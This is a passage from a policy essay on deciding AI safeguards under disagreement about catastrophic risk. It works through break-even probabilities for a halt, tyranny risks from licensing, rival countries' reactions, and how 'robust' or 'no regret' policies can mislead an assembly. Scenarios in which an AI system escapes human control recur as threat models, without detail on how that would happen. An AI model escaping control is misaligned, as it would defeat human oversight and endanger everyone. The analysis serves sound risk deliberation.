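Suppose a halt would delay new medicines and cause 10 million deaths in the good future, and would certainly prevent the deaths of all 8 billion people in the bad one. Counting only people alive today, the break-even probability is 10 million ÷ 8.01 billion, or 0.125%. The median sceptic, at 0.12%, would be close to indifferent. Someone who also counts future generations, and estimates that extinction would prevent 100 times as many lives, would have a threshold of about 0.001% and should support the halt even on the sceptic's estimate.

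Narayanan and Kapoor avoid such calculations partly because some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value, counting all the lives that might otherwise exist, and calculations with infinite values tend to produce absurd conclusions. But any method that scores policies in an extinction future has to give that future a number or treat it separately. Putting extinction at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100 makes it only 100 points worse than the best possible outcome, which many people would reject.

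Sceptics may still find their own estimates worrying. One told the Forecasting Research Institute, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. People like this have low break-even probabilities, and might accept a costly safeguard without changing their forecasts. An assembly could learn more by asking witnesses for their break-even probabilities as well as their forecasts.

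### Harms from safeguards and the reactions of rivals

A safeguard can also cause a disaster. A government that decides who may train advanced AI could use that power against its opponents, or the few licensed companies could become too powerful to regulate. Suppose that, in the good future, licensing has a 1% chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, a loss of 1,485 points. This adds about 15 points to c and roughly doubles the break-even probability, from 1% to 2%. For someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at 10%, the break-even probability is about 10%. The parties can then disagree about the probability of tyranny as they did about the probability of extinction, and nobody has a good record of forecasting either.

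Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this kind of escalation. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their account of AI's economic effects but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and that rival states can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever stricter controls, perhaps including approval for every new model. They cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software. Courts and officials eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption later became the basis of online banking.

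Their history is selective, as they partly acknowledge. Controls on nuclear weapons were extremely costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Whether advanced chips could play a similar role for AI is a factual question, and it is easier to answer than how likely extinction is. They also concede that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

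Rival countries pose a deeper problem for the break-even formula, which assumes that the government's actions don't change p. If one country halts training and a less careful country takes the lead, the halt may make catastrophe more likely. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker can learn little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether a particular action would change that chance.

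A simple alternative is to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without the safeguard. If a catastrophe is D points worse than any other outcome, and the safeguard lowers the score by k points whatever happens, the safeguard is worthwhile when the reduction in probability multiplied by D is greater than k. With D at 1,485 and k at 15, the safeguard has to reduce the probability by just over one percentage point. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.12% can't believe in a reduction that large, while a worried person who puts it at 20% can, but only after deciding how other countries would respond. If one country halting alone would raise the probability from 20% to 22%, even the worried person should oppose the halt.

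Rivals might also cooperate. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, although they compete over almost everything else. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can learn to live safely with advanced AI only if competing powers remain stable enough to allow it. But agreement can break down, as in one branch of CFG's scenarios, where governments negotiate a pause and then distrust one another as development continues in secret.

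Analysts can account for other countries' reactions by writing futures in which those countries copy the policy, ignore it or exploit it. This makes a halt by one country look worse and an international halt look better, which both camps could accept, but it doesn't show which reaction to expect.

### Mistaking a robust option for a safe one

A "robust" policy does acceptably well only across the futures that the analysts tested, but members of an assembly might reasonably assume that it will protect them. Incident reporting may be the better choice at any probability of catastrophe and still prevent very little. If it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, it would be well worth having, but a worried person would still face a 19% chance.

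No study has tested whether participants make this mistake, but the Californian water workshops give some reason to expect it, since most participants left more confident in the planners. Their confidence may have been justified, because the adaptive plans failed much less often. An assembly that did a similar exercise on AI could become just as confident about policies that have no effect in the worst future.

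The phrase "no regret" is even more misleading, because people would certainly regret having relied on incident reporting if an AI system then escaped control. Politicians could also pass the policies that everyone supports and use that agreement as an excuse to postpone the disputed ones. The *AI 2027* authors signed the joint essay while saying that alignment is extremely important and unsolved, so their support for audits doesn't mean they think audits are enough.

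Organisers could reduce the risk by avoiding both terms and showing, next to each recommended policy, what happens in the future where it does worst. They could also hold two votes, one on whether a policy is worth adopting and another on whether it would be enough if the worried witnesses are right. If members voted yes and then no on incident reporting, they would be recommending it while telling parliament that, if AI escapes control, the regulator might receive accurate reports and most people would still die.
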